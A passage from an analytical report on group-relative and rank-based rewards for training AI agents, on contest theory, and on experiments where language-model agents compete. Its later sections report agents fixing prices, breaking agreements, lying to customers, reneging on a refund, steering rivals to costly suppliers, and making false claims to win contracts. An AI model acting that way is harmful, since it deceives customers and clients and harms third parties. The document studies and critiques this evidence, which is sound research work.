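Pairing reduces the variety of conditions an agent meets. With 24 groups of eight, independent rollouts cover 192 schedules in each training step, while paired rollouts cover only 24. An agent might be slower to learn how to handle rare faults as a result. Sakib's test with two unfamiliar fault types found no such loss, but it covered only those two types in one simulator.

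Shared schedules also produce more groups in which every rollout gets the same reward, leaving the algorithm nothing to compare. Under tool faults, this happened in 52% to 54% of paired groups, compared with about 13% of independent ones. If a shared outage makes a task impossible, all eight rollouts fail and the algorithm learns nothing from them, although the developer has paid to run all eight. Some of the reward differences that shared schedules remove were due only to luck, so losing them does no harm. Sakib's counts don't measure how many of the others would have been useful.

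### Judges add noise of their own

A program can check whether a refund went through but can't easily assess the quality of a travel plan. For open-ended tasks like travel planning, developers often use another language model as a judge. The judge may score the same plan differently each time, or give longer plans higher scores regardless of quality.

Environment noise and judge noise are easy to confuse because both appear as unexplained differences in reward. To separate them, a developer can grade one finished rollout several times to reveal the judge's variation, then run the agent again on new schedules to reveal the environment's. They also need different remedies, since giving all the rollouts the same outage won't make the judge more consistent, and having the judge grade the same plan ten times won't correct for a booking site that was down when the agent wrote it.

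*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how judge noise can dominate training. As a model improves, its rollouts become more alike and their scores fall within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. In one example from training, the judge's scores for a single rollout varied about as much as the scores of different rollouts. GRPO then divides by the group's small standard deviation, which turns these small, noisy differences into advantages of normal size.

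### Replacing scores with a tournament

ArenaRL has the judge compare two rollouts at a time, on the theory that comparisons are more reliable than separate scores. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, to offset any preference for whichever comes first.

The pairings follow a seeded knockout. The model produces one rollout by always choosing the most likely next token, and the judge compares every other rollout with this reference to determine the seeds. The top seed meets the bottom seed, and so on, so the best rollouts are unlikely to eliminate each other early. With N rollouts, the seeding takes N − 1 comparisons and the knockout another N − 1.

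ArenaRL ranks rollouts by how far they get in the tournament, breaking ties by their average scores in earlier matches. It converts these ranks to evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for first place to 0 for last, then standardises the rewards as GRPO does.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights to plan trips, trying five formats with groups of eight. Before this training, the agent's win rate was 16.4%. The win rate is how often two other judge models preferred the agent's work to a reference solution, excluding ties.

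| Format | Comparisons for 8 rollouts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every rollout against one reference | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (rollouts with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did almost as well as comparing every pair and used half as many comparisons. In the main experiment, ArenaRL reached a 41.8% win rate, while GRPO with separate scores stayed at 16.4%, no better than before training.

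Ranking may not explain that whole gap. Zhang and colleagues had the judge assess only the final answers for GRPO, but for ArenaRL the judge also saw the agent's reasoning and tool use. The final evaluation covered both reasoning and answers. ArenaRL's rewards were therefore based on more information, and on criteria closer to the final evaluation's.

Rank rewards also magnify small differences. In a group of eight, they always produce the same advantages, from +1.43 for first place to −1.43 for last, even if all eight plans are equally good and the order is arbitrary. The method works only if the judge is better at comparing plans than at scoring them.

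### Repeating the tournament

A single knockout tournament can give a good rollout too low a score if it meets an even better one in the first round. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running the tournament several times with a new random draw each time. In the simplest version, the judge compares two rollouts at a time and the winner advances, so eight rollouts need 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 comparisons per tournament. Each rollout gets a point for every win across all the tournaments. The method then rescales the totals so that the best rollout in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0, adds a point for following the required format, and passes the result to GRPO.

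Another version puts four rollouts in each match and lets two advance. This takes only three calls to the judge per tournament, but the judge has more to read in each call.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights to write research reports. After one pass through the training data, the model scored 52.28 on the Deep Research Bench benchmark when its rewards came from three repeats of the simple knockout, and 46.25 when they came from comparing every pair. Comparing every pair took 28 comparisons instead of 21 and about 30% more training time. After the second pass, the model trained with the best version of *Tournament-GRPO* scored 55.09.

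This is a 4.38-point gain over GDPO, the strongest alternative in the table. Yang and colleagues give the gain as 4.52 points, but that is the gap to comparing every pair, which scored slightly lower than GDPO.

The effect of the repeats is harder to interpret. If they only reduced noise, more of them should help, but after the first pass the simple knockout scored 42.40 with one repeat, 52.28 with three and 46.33 with four. Yang and colleagues suggest that the best number depends on the stage of training. A simpler explanation is chance, since they trained each version only once. They repeated some evaluations of the finished models and found very little variation, but that doesn't show how much scores would vary between training runs.

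Repeating the tournament also can't correct a consistent bias in the judge. Yang and colleagues set the judge to always choose its most likely answer, so a new draw changes which rollouts are compared, but a judge biased towards long reports will favour them in every tournament.

A check with a second judge, which was not used in training, gives better support for the method. All four tested versions scored between 38.6 and 43.1, while the best alternative scored 35.5. This makes it unlikely that the agents had only learned to score well with one judge, although both judges came from the Qwen family and may share some preferences.

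Yang and colleagues also warn against using tournament rewards to track progress because, like other relative rewards, they don't rise when the whole group improves.

### Tournaments only where the grader finds no difference

A reliable grader does not need to be replaced. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary answer checker for mathematics and science problems and adds a judge only when the rollouts in a group are all correct or all wrong, because such groups provide no training signal for GRPO. The judge compares the reasoning in the rollouts, so it can favour a sound proof over a lucky guess.

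Rollouts finish at different times, so the tournament runs as they arrive, and the judge compares each new one with the current best, worst and median. The second rollout has only one possible opponent and the third has two, so a group of eight needs at most 1 + 2 + 3 × 5 = 18 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. About 43% of groups went to the judge, so the average across all groups was 7.7 comparisons.

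Rollouts' win rates aren't directly comparable because some rollouts face stronger opponents than others. Zhou and colleagues therefore fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each rollout a strength. As with Elo ratings, the gap between two strengths is used to predict the winner. They rescale the strengths so that the weakest rollout gets 0 and the strongest gets 1.

A model with 8 billion weights averaged 53.9 on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and code when trained with this method, compared with 46.3 when trained on the answer checker alone. Using tournaments for every group, even those where the checker already gave the rollouts different scores, produced an average of 51.6. Training steps were also 27% faster with the method, because the system no longer had to discard uninformative groups and generate new ones.

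Most of the improvement seems to come from learning from these groups at all, with or without a tournament. When the judge scored each rollout separately, the average was already 51.3. Comparing every pair in a tournament raised it to 53.5, adding about 2 points to a gain of 5. The judge, with 685 billion weights, was also far larger than the model being trained, so some of the gain may reflect the judge's knowledge of mathematics. Smaller judges also produced large improvements, however.

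Creating differences where the checker found none carries some risk. If eight correct solutions are equally sound, the rescaling still gives one of them 0 and another 1, so the algorithm discourages good reasoning, as it does after a grading error. If all eight are wrong, the algorithm encourages the most convincing wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues report that the judge tends to penalise gaps in correct solutions and to prefer structured attempts among wrong ones, which would make these differences useful on the whole.

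### What ranks leave out

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, which discards the absolute size of the gaps between them. A group with scores between 0.80 and 0.81 gets the same advantages as a group with the same pattern of scores between 0 and 1. GRPO still keeps the relative sizes of the gaps within a group, which ranks would discard.

Suppose one of eight travel plans is excellent and the other seven are mediocre and almost identical. With accurate scores, GRPO gives the excellent plan an advantage of about +2.47 and each of the others about −0.35. With ArenaRL's rank rewards, the excellent plan gets only +1.43, while the second plan gets +1.02 and the seventh gets −1.02, although they are almost identical. Rank rewards therefore reinforce the best plan less and train the model strongly on trivial differences, but they also prevent a single absurd score from dominating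 the group.

*Tournament-GRPO* and *Reasoning Arena* can produce uneven gaps between rollouts' scores, because a rollout that wins nearly all its matches scores well above the rest. But their judges only pick the winner of each match, so the gaps reflect how consistently one rollout beats another, not how much better it is.

Rewarding agents relative to a group can change which behaviour they learn. Suppose an agent can plan a trip in two ways. The safe plan always scores 6 points. The risky plan scores 7 points 80% of the time and 0 otherwise, when the traveller misses a connection. The safe plan is better on average, with 6 points against 5.6. But the risky plan beats the safe one 80% of the time, so a reward based on rank will train the agent to choose the risky plan.

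## Do prizes for rank make agents take more risk?

Prizes for rank favour risky choices when many agents compete and only the top few win anything. They can favour caution when there are few rivals or when nearly everyone gets a prize. The evidence on how people respond is mixed, and the experiments on AI agents so far don't separate the effect of rank from other reasons to take risks.

### One gamble in different contests

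Suppose agent A always scores 1, while agent B scores 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. B's average score is 4, but A beats B 60% of the time. If A instead competes against nine copies of B whose scores are independent, A comes first only when all nine score 0, which has a probability of 0.6⁹, or about 1%.

The number of prizes matters as well as the number of rivals. The table shows how often each agent wins a prize if a random draw breaks any ties.

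| A's rivals | Prizes | A wins a prize | Each copy of B wins a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B | First place only | 60% | 40% |
| Two copies of B | First place only | 36% | 32% |
| Three copies of B | First place only | 22% | 26% |
| Nine copies of B | First place only | 1% | 11% |
| Nine copies of B | Equal prizes for all but the last | 99.97% | 89% |

None of these contests measures an agent's average score. If B's good score were 2 instead of 10, its average would be 0.8, below A's, yet every number in the table would stay the same. A contest for first place among ten agents would then favour B, the worse agent. With the original scores, A is the worse agent, and the contest between two favours A.

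Large fields favour agents that gamble because at least one of them will probably get lucky, but this requires each agent's luck to be independent of the others'. If all nine copies of B shared a noise schedule that determined whether the gamble paid off, they would all score 10 or all score 0. A would then come first 60% of the time, as it does against a single B.

### A contest over when to stop

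Unlike A and B, the players in Nutz and Zhang's *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021) can choose how much risk to take. The paper generalises a model by Seel and Strack in which only the top player wins a prize.

Each player starts with the same capital, which moves up and down at random. It may also have a drift, an average tendency to rise or fall. A player can stop at any time, and their capital at that moment becomes their score. A player whose capital reaches zero is bankrupt and scores zero. Players cannot see each other's capital. Once everyone has stopped, players receive prizes according to their rank.

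With ten players, $100 of starting capital, no drift and a single prize of 1, the equilibrium follows in three steps:

1. Let u(x) be the prize a player can expect after stopping with x dollars. In equilibrium, stopping and continuing must be equally attractive. Capital without drift is as likely to gain a dollar as to lose one, so u must be a straight line. If it curved upwards somewhere, players there would always continue, and if it curved downwards, they would always stop.
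2. A bankrupt player comes last, so u(0) = 0. All ten players have the same prospects at the start, so u(100) = 1/10. The line is therefore u(x) = x/1000. It reaches the full prize at $1,000, and nobody continues beyond that.
3. Let F(x) be the probability that a player finishes with less than x dollars. A player who stops at x wins if all nine rivals finish lower, which has probability F(x)⁹. Setting this equal to x/1000 gives

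*F(x) = (x/1000)^(1/9)*

The probability of finishing below $50 is then (1/20)^(1/9), or about 72%. Half the players finish with less than about $2.

Now suppose the same budget pays 1/9 to everyone except the last player. The line u(x) = x/1000 stays the same, but it reaches the top prize at only $111. A player who stops at x gets a prize unless all nine rivals finish higher, so

*(1/9) × [1 − (1 − F(x))⁹] = x/1000*

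At $50 this gives F = 1 − 0.55^(1/9), or about 6%. Players have no reason to aim for more than $111, which they can reach from $100 with little danger of bankruptcy.

Nutz and Zhang's formulas also give the scores that a designer can expect at each place.

| Who gets a prize | Players below $50 | Average score | Expected score in first place | Expected score in fifth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
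| First place only | 72% | $100 | $526 | $22 |
| Top seven, equally | 23% | $100 | $143 | $126 |
| All but the last, equally | 6% | $100 | $111 | $110 |

The best prizes depend on whose performance the designer wants to improve:

- **The average player.** Without drift, prizes make no difference, because a fair gamble doesn't change the average. If capital tends to fall, equal prizes for all but the last are best. If it tends to rise slightly, winner-takes-all is best. (Nutz and Zhang limit the upward drift so that players don't go on for ever.)
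- **The top player.** Winner-takes-all is best whatever the drift. Even when gambling loses money on average, the wider spread of scores raises the top score by more than the drift lowers it.
- **The median player.** For fifth place out of ten, equal prizes for the top seven are best without drift, although equal prizes for the top six do almost as well, at $126.3 against $126.4.

When the drift is downward, each extra moment of play loses money on average, and more unequal prizes make players continue for longer. The average loss is largest when the drift is only mildly downward, because players stop early when the decline is steep. A firm could therefore lose heavily by offering one large prize for a gamble that is only slightly unfavourable.

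The model leaves out differences in ability and assumes that players reach the equilibrium. An AI agent might not do so if it never tries the equilibrium strategies during training.

### Risk as a substitute for effort

In Lazear and Rosen's tournament model, workers choose how hard to work but can't change how much luck affects their output. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) lets them choose both. In its only equilibrium, workers take excessive risk and make little effort.

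The density of near ties helps explain why. Suppose two workers each have private luck with a variance of 25, and one produces 10 fewer parcels than the other on average. The less productive worker wins about 8% of the time. Switching to a method with the same average but a variance of 2,500 raises that worker's chance of winning to about 42%.

If both workers take this much risk, one extra parcel raises either worker's chance of winning by only about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 5.6 before, so neither has much reason to work harder. In training, a rank reward would likewise give an agent little information about small improvements in its skill.

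Hvide's remedy is to give the top prize to the worker with the most moderate output instead of the highest. Low risk and high effort can then be an equilibrium. Hvide suggests that this may help explain workplace norms that seem to promote mediocrity.

People only partly followed the theory in an experiment by Nieken, reviewed in *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024). They worked less when a tournament was noisier, as the theory predicts, but didn't choose the highest available risk.

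### What fund managers do

Mutual fund managers compete for rank because investors put new money disproportionately into the best-performing funds, and managers' fees are usually a percentage of the money they manage. A manager who is behind in June might therefore take more risk in the second half of the year.

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, found evidence that prizes for rank increase risk-taking in 334 growth-oriented funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds losing at mid-year tended to increase their volatility more than winning funds did. The difference grew as the industry expanded and investors became more aware of performance.

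Taylor (2003), in *Risk-taking behavior in mutual fund tournaments*, concluded the opposite, that the fund in the lead takes more risk. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, describe Taylor's model as a game between two funds that each choose a risky or a riskless investment.

A small example shows how a leader can end up taking more risk. Suppose two funds each choose between the stock market and cash, and one has a lead small enough for the market's return to erase. If both make the same choice, they earn the same return and the leader stays ahead. The leader therefore wants to match its rival's choice, while the rival wants to choose differently.

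Now suppose the market beats cash 60% of the time. Cash is then the more dangerous choice for the leader, because a leader in cash loses to a rival in the market 60% of the time, while a leader in the market loses to a rival in cash only 40% of the time. In equilibrium, the leader picks the market with probability 0.6 and the rival picks it with probability 0.4.

In Chen and colleagues' own model, each fund has its own luck, so a leader can't protect itself by copying its rivals. With two funds, the leader takes as little risk as possible and the trailing fund takes as much as possible. With three or more, every fund starts with maximum risk. Later, the leader cuts its risk only if it is far enough ahead, because it has to beat the luckiest of several rivals.

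They tested this on US funds from 1999 to 2022. Funds in the leading group at the end of June cut their annualised volatility by 0.42 percentage points compared with funds in the middle, and those with the largest leads cut it most. This fits the model, but trailing funds also cut their volatility, by 0.34 points, which is inconsistent with it. Leaders still took slightly less risk than trailing funds, as Brown and colleagues found, but the difference was under 0.1 points and didn't come from trailing funds taking more risk to catch up.

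Fear of dismissal may explain the trailing funds' caution. *Termination Risk, Multiple Managers and Mutual Fund Tournaments*, which covers 1992 to 1999, reports that this fear restrained managers who were far behind, while funds just below the top had stronger incentives to add risk than those at the top. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, also found that managers' risk-taking depends on whether the risk of losing their jobs or the prospect of higher pay matters more. Dismissing the worst performer works like giving everyone else a prize, which encourages caution in Nutz and Zhang's model too.

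These studies compare funds whose managers face many incentives at once. Brookins and colleagues instead assigned people to pay schemes at random. Each person guessed whether most of 15 hidden cards were red or green, and could turn some over first. Turning over more cards made each guess safer but left less time for other guesses.

When people knew nothing about their peers, competitive pay could lead them to check more cards than non-competitive pay did. They checked fewer under competitive pay only when they saw both their peers' strategies and scores. A prize for rank therefore doesn't always increase risk-taking, and an experiment needs to control what contestants know as well as how they earn prizes.

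Rank can also affect people without any prize money. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (Nishihata and Otani, 2024) found that pressure from rivals led lifters in amateur bench press competitions to attempt heavier weights. Lifters trying to overtake someone were less likely to complete the lift.

### Paying for the best of several attempts

Some training methods for language models resemble a winner-takes-all contest. The model attempts each task k times, and the training objective depends only on the best attempt. With pass/fail grading, this objective is pass@k, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds:

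*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

Here p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. With graded scores, the objective is max@k, the expected score of the best of k attempts. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that take many actions in each attempt.

Training aims to raise the best score in the group, so the attempts contribute to a shared result more than they compete. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) explains that an attempt's credit is its expected improvement over the best of the other attempts. If an attempt scores 9 and the next best scores 7, it gets a credit of 2 in that group and the others get none. Unlike a rank reward, this credit depends on the winning margin.

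Best-of-k training can still favour gambles. The safe trip plan always scores 6, while the risky one scores 7 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The best of two safe attempts scores 6. The best of two risky attempts averages 7 × (1 − 0.2²) = 6.72 if their outcomes are independent, so training on max@2 would favour the risky plan even though the safe plan scores higher on average for a single trip.

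Whether this is a mistake depends on how people use the agent. If they can check k finished attempts and keep the best, as they often can with code, max@k measures what they get. It doesn't for travel, because a traveller can't take several trips and keep the best one.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) demonstrates the same effect in a toy problem. An agent aims at a number, and its attempts scatter around that target with a standard deviation of 0.1. An attempt that lands between 0 and 1 earns the square of its value, and one that lands above 1 earns nothing. As k increases, the best target moves closer to 1. A larger share of attempts then overshoot, but the best of the k attempts is likely to earn more.

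They also trained language models on mathematics problems with pass/fail grading. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | k in training | Solved with one attempt | Solved with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 1 | 22.2 | 42.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 8 | 20.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1 | 51.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 8 | 48.6 | 61.9 |

Training with k = 8 lowered success on a single attempt by about 2 points and raised success over 16 attempts by 5 to 6 points. Walder and Karkhanis report that gradually changing k during training can improve both.

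One reason to use pass@k is to encourage varied answers. Suppose one method solves 60% of problems, another solves the other 40%, and the model can't predict which method a problem needs. If it always uses the first method, it solves 60% of problems, however many attempts it gets. If it picks a method at random for each attempt, it solves 50% with one attempt and 99.6% with eight.

The drop in single-attempt success looks like the cost of gambling, but it has a different cause. On any one pass/fail problem, pass@k rises exactly when p rises, so a gamble that lowers p can't help. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trace the drop to conflicts between problems. Training on pass@k weights an improvement in p by

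*k(1 − p)^(k − 1)*

With k = 8, this weight is about 5.6 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Average success can fall if changes that help with hard problems make the model worse at easier ones. In the example with two methods, using the second method more often helps with 40% of problems and hurts with 60%.

The language-model results in the table are therefore not evidence of gambling. The toy problem is better evidence because its graded rewards allow a real trade-off between average and best scores. But neither experiment involves agents competing for rank.

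### Language models in a race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a simplified race between AI companies, with a prize for the leader. In each round, every player chooses Safe, which adds 1 to its progress, or Unsafe, which adds 1.5. In the two-player version, Unsafe also earns 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the other player does. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one.

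The player with the most progress wins 100 points, and tied leaders share them. Only a winner then risks a setback, which wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The prize gives each player a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. Suppose two players race for nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90%. If both always choose Safe, each gets 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, it wins the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback, and its expected total rises to about 99. If both always choose Unsafe, each has an expected total of about 7.

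In the first five rounds of two-player races, the models chose Unsafe at very different rates: 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. People in an earlier experiment with the same game averaged 56%, but they differed much more from one another than runs of the same model did.

These rates don't show how much risk the prize for rank caused. Unsafe earns more points in every round, so an agent could choose it even if rank had no effect on its decisions. Pham and colleagues don't describe a version of the race that paid players only for their own scores.

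Comparing leaders with trailing players doesn't solve the problem. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of decisions when it was leading and 33% when it was last, which might look like taking risks to catch up. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rates were 84% and 87%. When the prompt described GPT-5-nano's company as led by a risk-seeking executive, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

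Pham and colleagues point out that players who often choose Unsafe are more likely to take the lead, because Unsafe moves them forward faster. The experiment didn't assign positions at random, so a player's position may be a result of its risk-taking as well as a cause. The prompt had a much larger effect than position. Changing its description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points across the models tested.

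It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move changes the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. Larger models may do better, but an agent that can't work out the odds isn't taking a calculated risk when it chooses Unsafe.

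### The missing test

An experimenter could test whether prizes for rank cause gambling by giving agents the same choice under different reward rules. One option scores 1 for certain. The other scores 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, with a separate draw for each agent. The gamble averages only 0.8, so an agent trying to maximise its own average score should never take it.

| Pay | Number of agents | Option with the higher expected pay |
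|---|---|---|
| Own score | 2 or 10 | Certain score |
| Prize for first place | 2 | Certain score |
| Prize for first place | 10 | Gamble |
| Equal prizes for all but the last | 10 | Certain score |

If agents took the gamble only in the contest for first place among ten, the prize for rank would be the likely cause. If they took it under every rule, they would be prone to gambling or bad at calculating the odds. The experimenter should first check that the agents can calculate the odds, then assign the pay rules at random. Apart from the pay rule, the wording of the instructions should stay the same. Alpha Arena's rank-aware mode, by contrast, changed both the models' goal and the information they saw.

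A second version could give some randomly chosen agents a head start and tell only half of all the agents their position. This would separate the effect of being behind from the effect of knowing about it.

Training needs a separate test, because an algorithm can reinforce a gamble even if the agent doesn't know it is competing. The experimenter would train identical copies of a model under each reward rule, then compare the average and spread of their scores. Each rule would need many training runs to average out luck.

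## Do agents deceive or harm rivals in order to rank higher?

An agent rewarded for its rank can gain by harming its rivals, and language models in simulated contests have lied to customers, broken agreements and belittled their opponents. It is much less clear from these experiments that competition caused this behaviour. Most of them did not test agents pursuing the same goal without a rival, and agents that worked alone often deceived people or did harm anyway.

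### What an agent gains by harming a rival

Suppose an agent can take an action that lowers its own score by 1 point and one rival's score by 3. Its absolute reward falls by 1, but if it has no other rivals, its relative reward rises by 2. If it has ten rivals, the action lowers their average score by only 0.3, so its relative reward changes by −1 + 0.3 = −0.7.

Harming one rival raises a relative reward if

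*harm to the rival / number of rivals > cost to the agent*

In this example, harming a rival gains the agent points if it has one or two rivals, makes no difference with three, and loses it points with four or more. If the agent can hurt all its rivals at once, the incentive doesn't shrink as their number grows. An agent that slowed down a service all its rivals use, lowering each one's score by 3 points, would gain 2 points however many rivals it had.

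Rank rewards can make it worth harming a single rival even in a large field. For example, an agent that is second of eleven and trails the leader by 1.5 points can move into first place with an act that lowers its own score by 1 point and the leader's by 3, as long as it was more than 1 point ahead of third. Under winner-takes-all, it then collects the whole prize.

In Lazear and Rosen's contest between two workers, taking one parcel from the rival raises a worker's chance of winning as much as delivering one more. Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) concludes that firms whose workers can sabotage one another should narrow the pay gap between winners and losers, although this also weakens the incentive to work.

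Lying to customers, unlike sabotage, can raise an agent's own score. Suppose a false claim wins a shop four customers, all from its only competitor. The shop gains 4 under an absolute reward that counts its customers, and 8 under a relative reward that subtracts the competitor's count. Both rewards encourage the lie, though the relative one does so more strongly. Researchers can therefore attribute a seller's lies to competition only if an experiment shows that the seller would lie less without a competitor.

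### Price-fixing between rival shops

Agents that meet repeatedly may do better by colluding than by competing. Suppose two shops sell the same bottled water, and each earns $60 a day while both keep the price high. If one undercuts the other, it earns $100 that day and its rival earns nothing, but the price war that follows leaves each with $20 a day. Cheating gains a shop $40 once and loses it $40 on every later day, so keeping the agreement earns more on average if the chance of another day's trading is always above 50%.

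This reasoning assumes that the shops want money. If each shop were instead rewarded for how much more it made than the other, both would get zero by keeping the agreement, while a shop that cheated would get 100 on the first day and lose nothing later. A relative reward therefore removes the reason for two sellers to fix prices, though two could still collude against a third.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the startup Andon Labs, several models run competing vending machines at the same location. TechFeed reports that the models can email, trade with and pay one another. They know the others are AIs, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine. A single-player version gives one model $500 and a simulated year, and scores it only on its final bank balance.

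Several models have fixed prices in the Arena. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with a rival on a price for bottled water. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5.

In a simulated vending competition between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the agents often broke their agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law,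 but later moved towards similar coordination.

Opus 5 still came second in the round of 24 July, with about $7,000 to GPT's $7,400 and Kimi's $3,200. (Vending Times puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but TechFeed gives that figure as its average over five single-player runs.)

Some agents targeted rivals directly. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer. A second-hand account, AI in Arabia's *ai vending machines form cartel over profit orders*, describes Claude steering competitors towards expensive suppliers.

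These tactics don't require a reward for rank, because an absolute reward can also encourage sabotage if agents compete for the same customers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes winning as maximising the money balance over time, which is an absolute reward. Machines at one location share customers, so a rival with higher costs has to charge more and may lose some customers to the agent.

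Deceiving customers doesn't require a rival either. TechRadar reports that, outside the Arena, Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then decided not to pay, reasoning that "every dollar matters".

### Training models to win over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the version that most of these simulated people preferred. The other also taught it to predict their comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

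El and Zou report these results:

- **Sales** rose by 6.3%, with 14.0% more deceptive marketing.
- **Vote share** rose by 4.9%, with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric.
- **Social media engagement** rose by 7.5%, with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The gains are percentage points above a 50% win rate. A 6.3% rise in sales means the audience preferred the trained model's pitch to the original model's 56.3% of the time. The increases in harm are relative, and most start from low rates. In sales and elections, the gain and the harm come from different training runs. The table shows each kind of harm beside the win rate from the same run.

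| Behaviour | Model and training | Win rate | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen, choices only | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Populism in elections | Qwen, choices only | 52.4% | 26.69% | 30.01% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen, choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
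| Disinformation on social media | Llama, choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand, which is within the grader's noise. El and Zou ran the grader, GPT-4o, three times, and in two runs the trained and untrained models had the same rate, 2.54%.

Better evidence comes from a second simulated audience, which El and Zou defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Training Llama on that audience's choices and comments raised misrepresentation from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every run of the grader showed an increase. Populism rose with both audiences. But with the second, election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

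Real people liked the trained model's pitches about as much as the simulated audience did. They preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. If deception was as rare as the grader found, it can explain only a small part of that lead. The grader flagged 2.6% of pitches, and if those had won every time instead of half the time, they would have added 1.3 percentage points.

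The study also doesn't isolate the effect of competition. The two pitches in a training pair came from the same model, and neither could affect the other, much like isolated copies in group-relative training. El and Zou had no condition in which the audience rated one pitch by itself. Their results are evidence about training a model for approval, which could have similar effects even if the company using the model had no competitors.

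### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models bid against each other for contracts in 50 scenarios. In one, a client has $5,000 and needs a website in 14 days. One bidder can meet the budget but needs 21 days, and the other can meet the deadline but charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants.

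GPT-4o plays the client, who sees only what the bidders say. It also audits the bidders by comparing their claims with their true abilities. After a session, an agent considers why it won or lost and rewrites its own instructions once.

When the instructions didn't mention deception, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before any rewriting and in 90% to 98% afterwards. The share of turns that contained a falsehood rose in every model, by 12 to 20 percentage points, so rewriting made deception more frequent, but most of the deception was already present before it.

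The effect on winning is harder to interpret, because the figures don't show who won most of the contests before the rewriting. The models' win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%. Before the rewriting, they won at most 10% of contests as the first bidder and at most 4% as the second, even though the client's instructions require it to name a winner.

Ying and colleagues also advised some agents to win without lying, and found that these agents' strategies transferred less well to new scenarios than deceptive ones. However, this was a poor test of honesty because the basic instructions in those runs still allowed deception, and two of the three models that got the advice made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without it.

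GPT-4o seems a reasonable substitute for a person reading the same bids, since human experts agreed with its choice of winner in 96% of 50 sampled sessions. But a real client could also check references or refuse to pay for late work, and a real bidder would have a reputation to lose.

The experiment had no condition with a single bidder. A lone bidder would have the same reason to lie if the client could turn it down, because an honest bid would still fail to meet the client's requirements.

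### Rivals or the threat of removal?

*The Hunger Game Debate* does have a control group, the ordinary debates described earlier. The competitive prompt calls the debate a zero-sum game with one winner and warns that the loser "will be removed from the platform". A language model scored the answers for flattery, inflammatory language, puffery and aggressiveness.

| Task | Ordinary debate, 4 agents | Competitive debate, 4 agents | Competitive debate, 10 agents |
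|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with one correct answer | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
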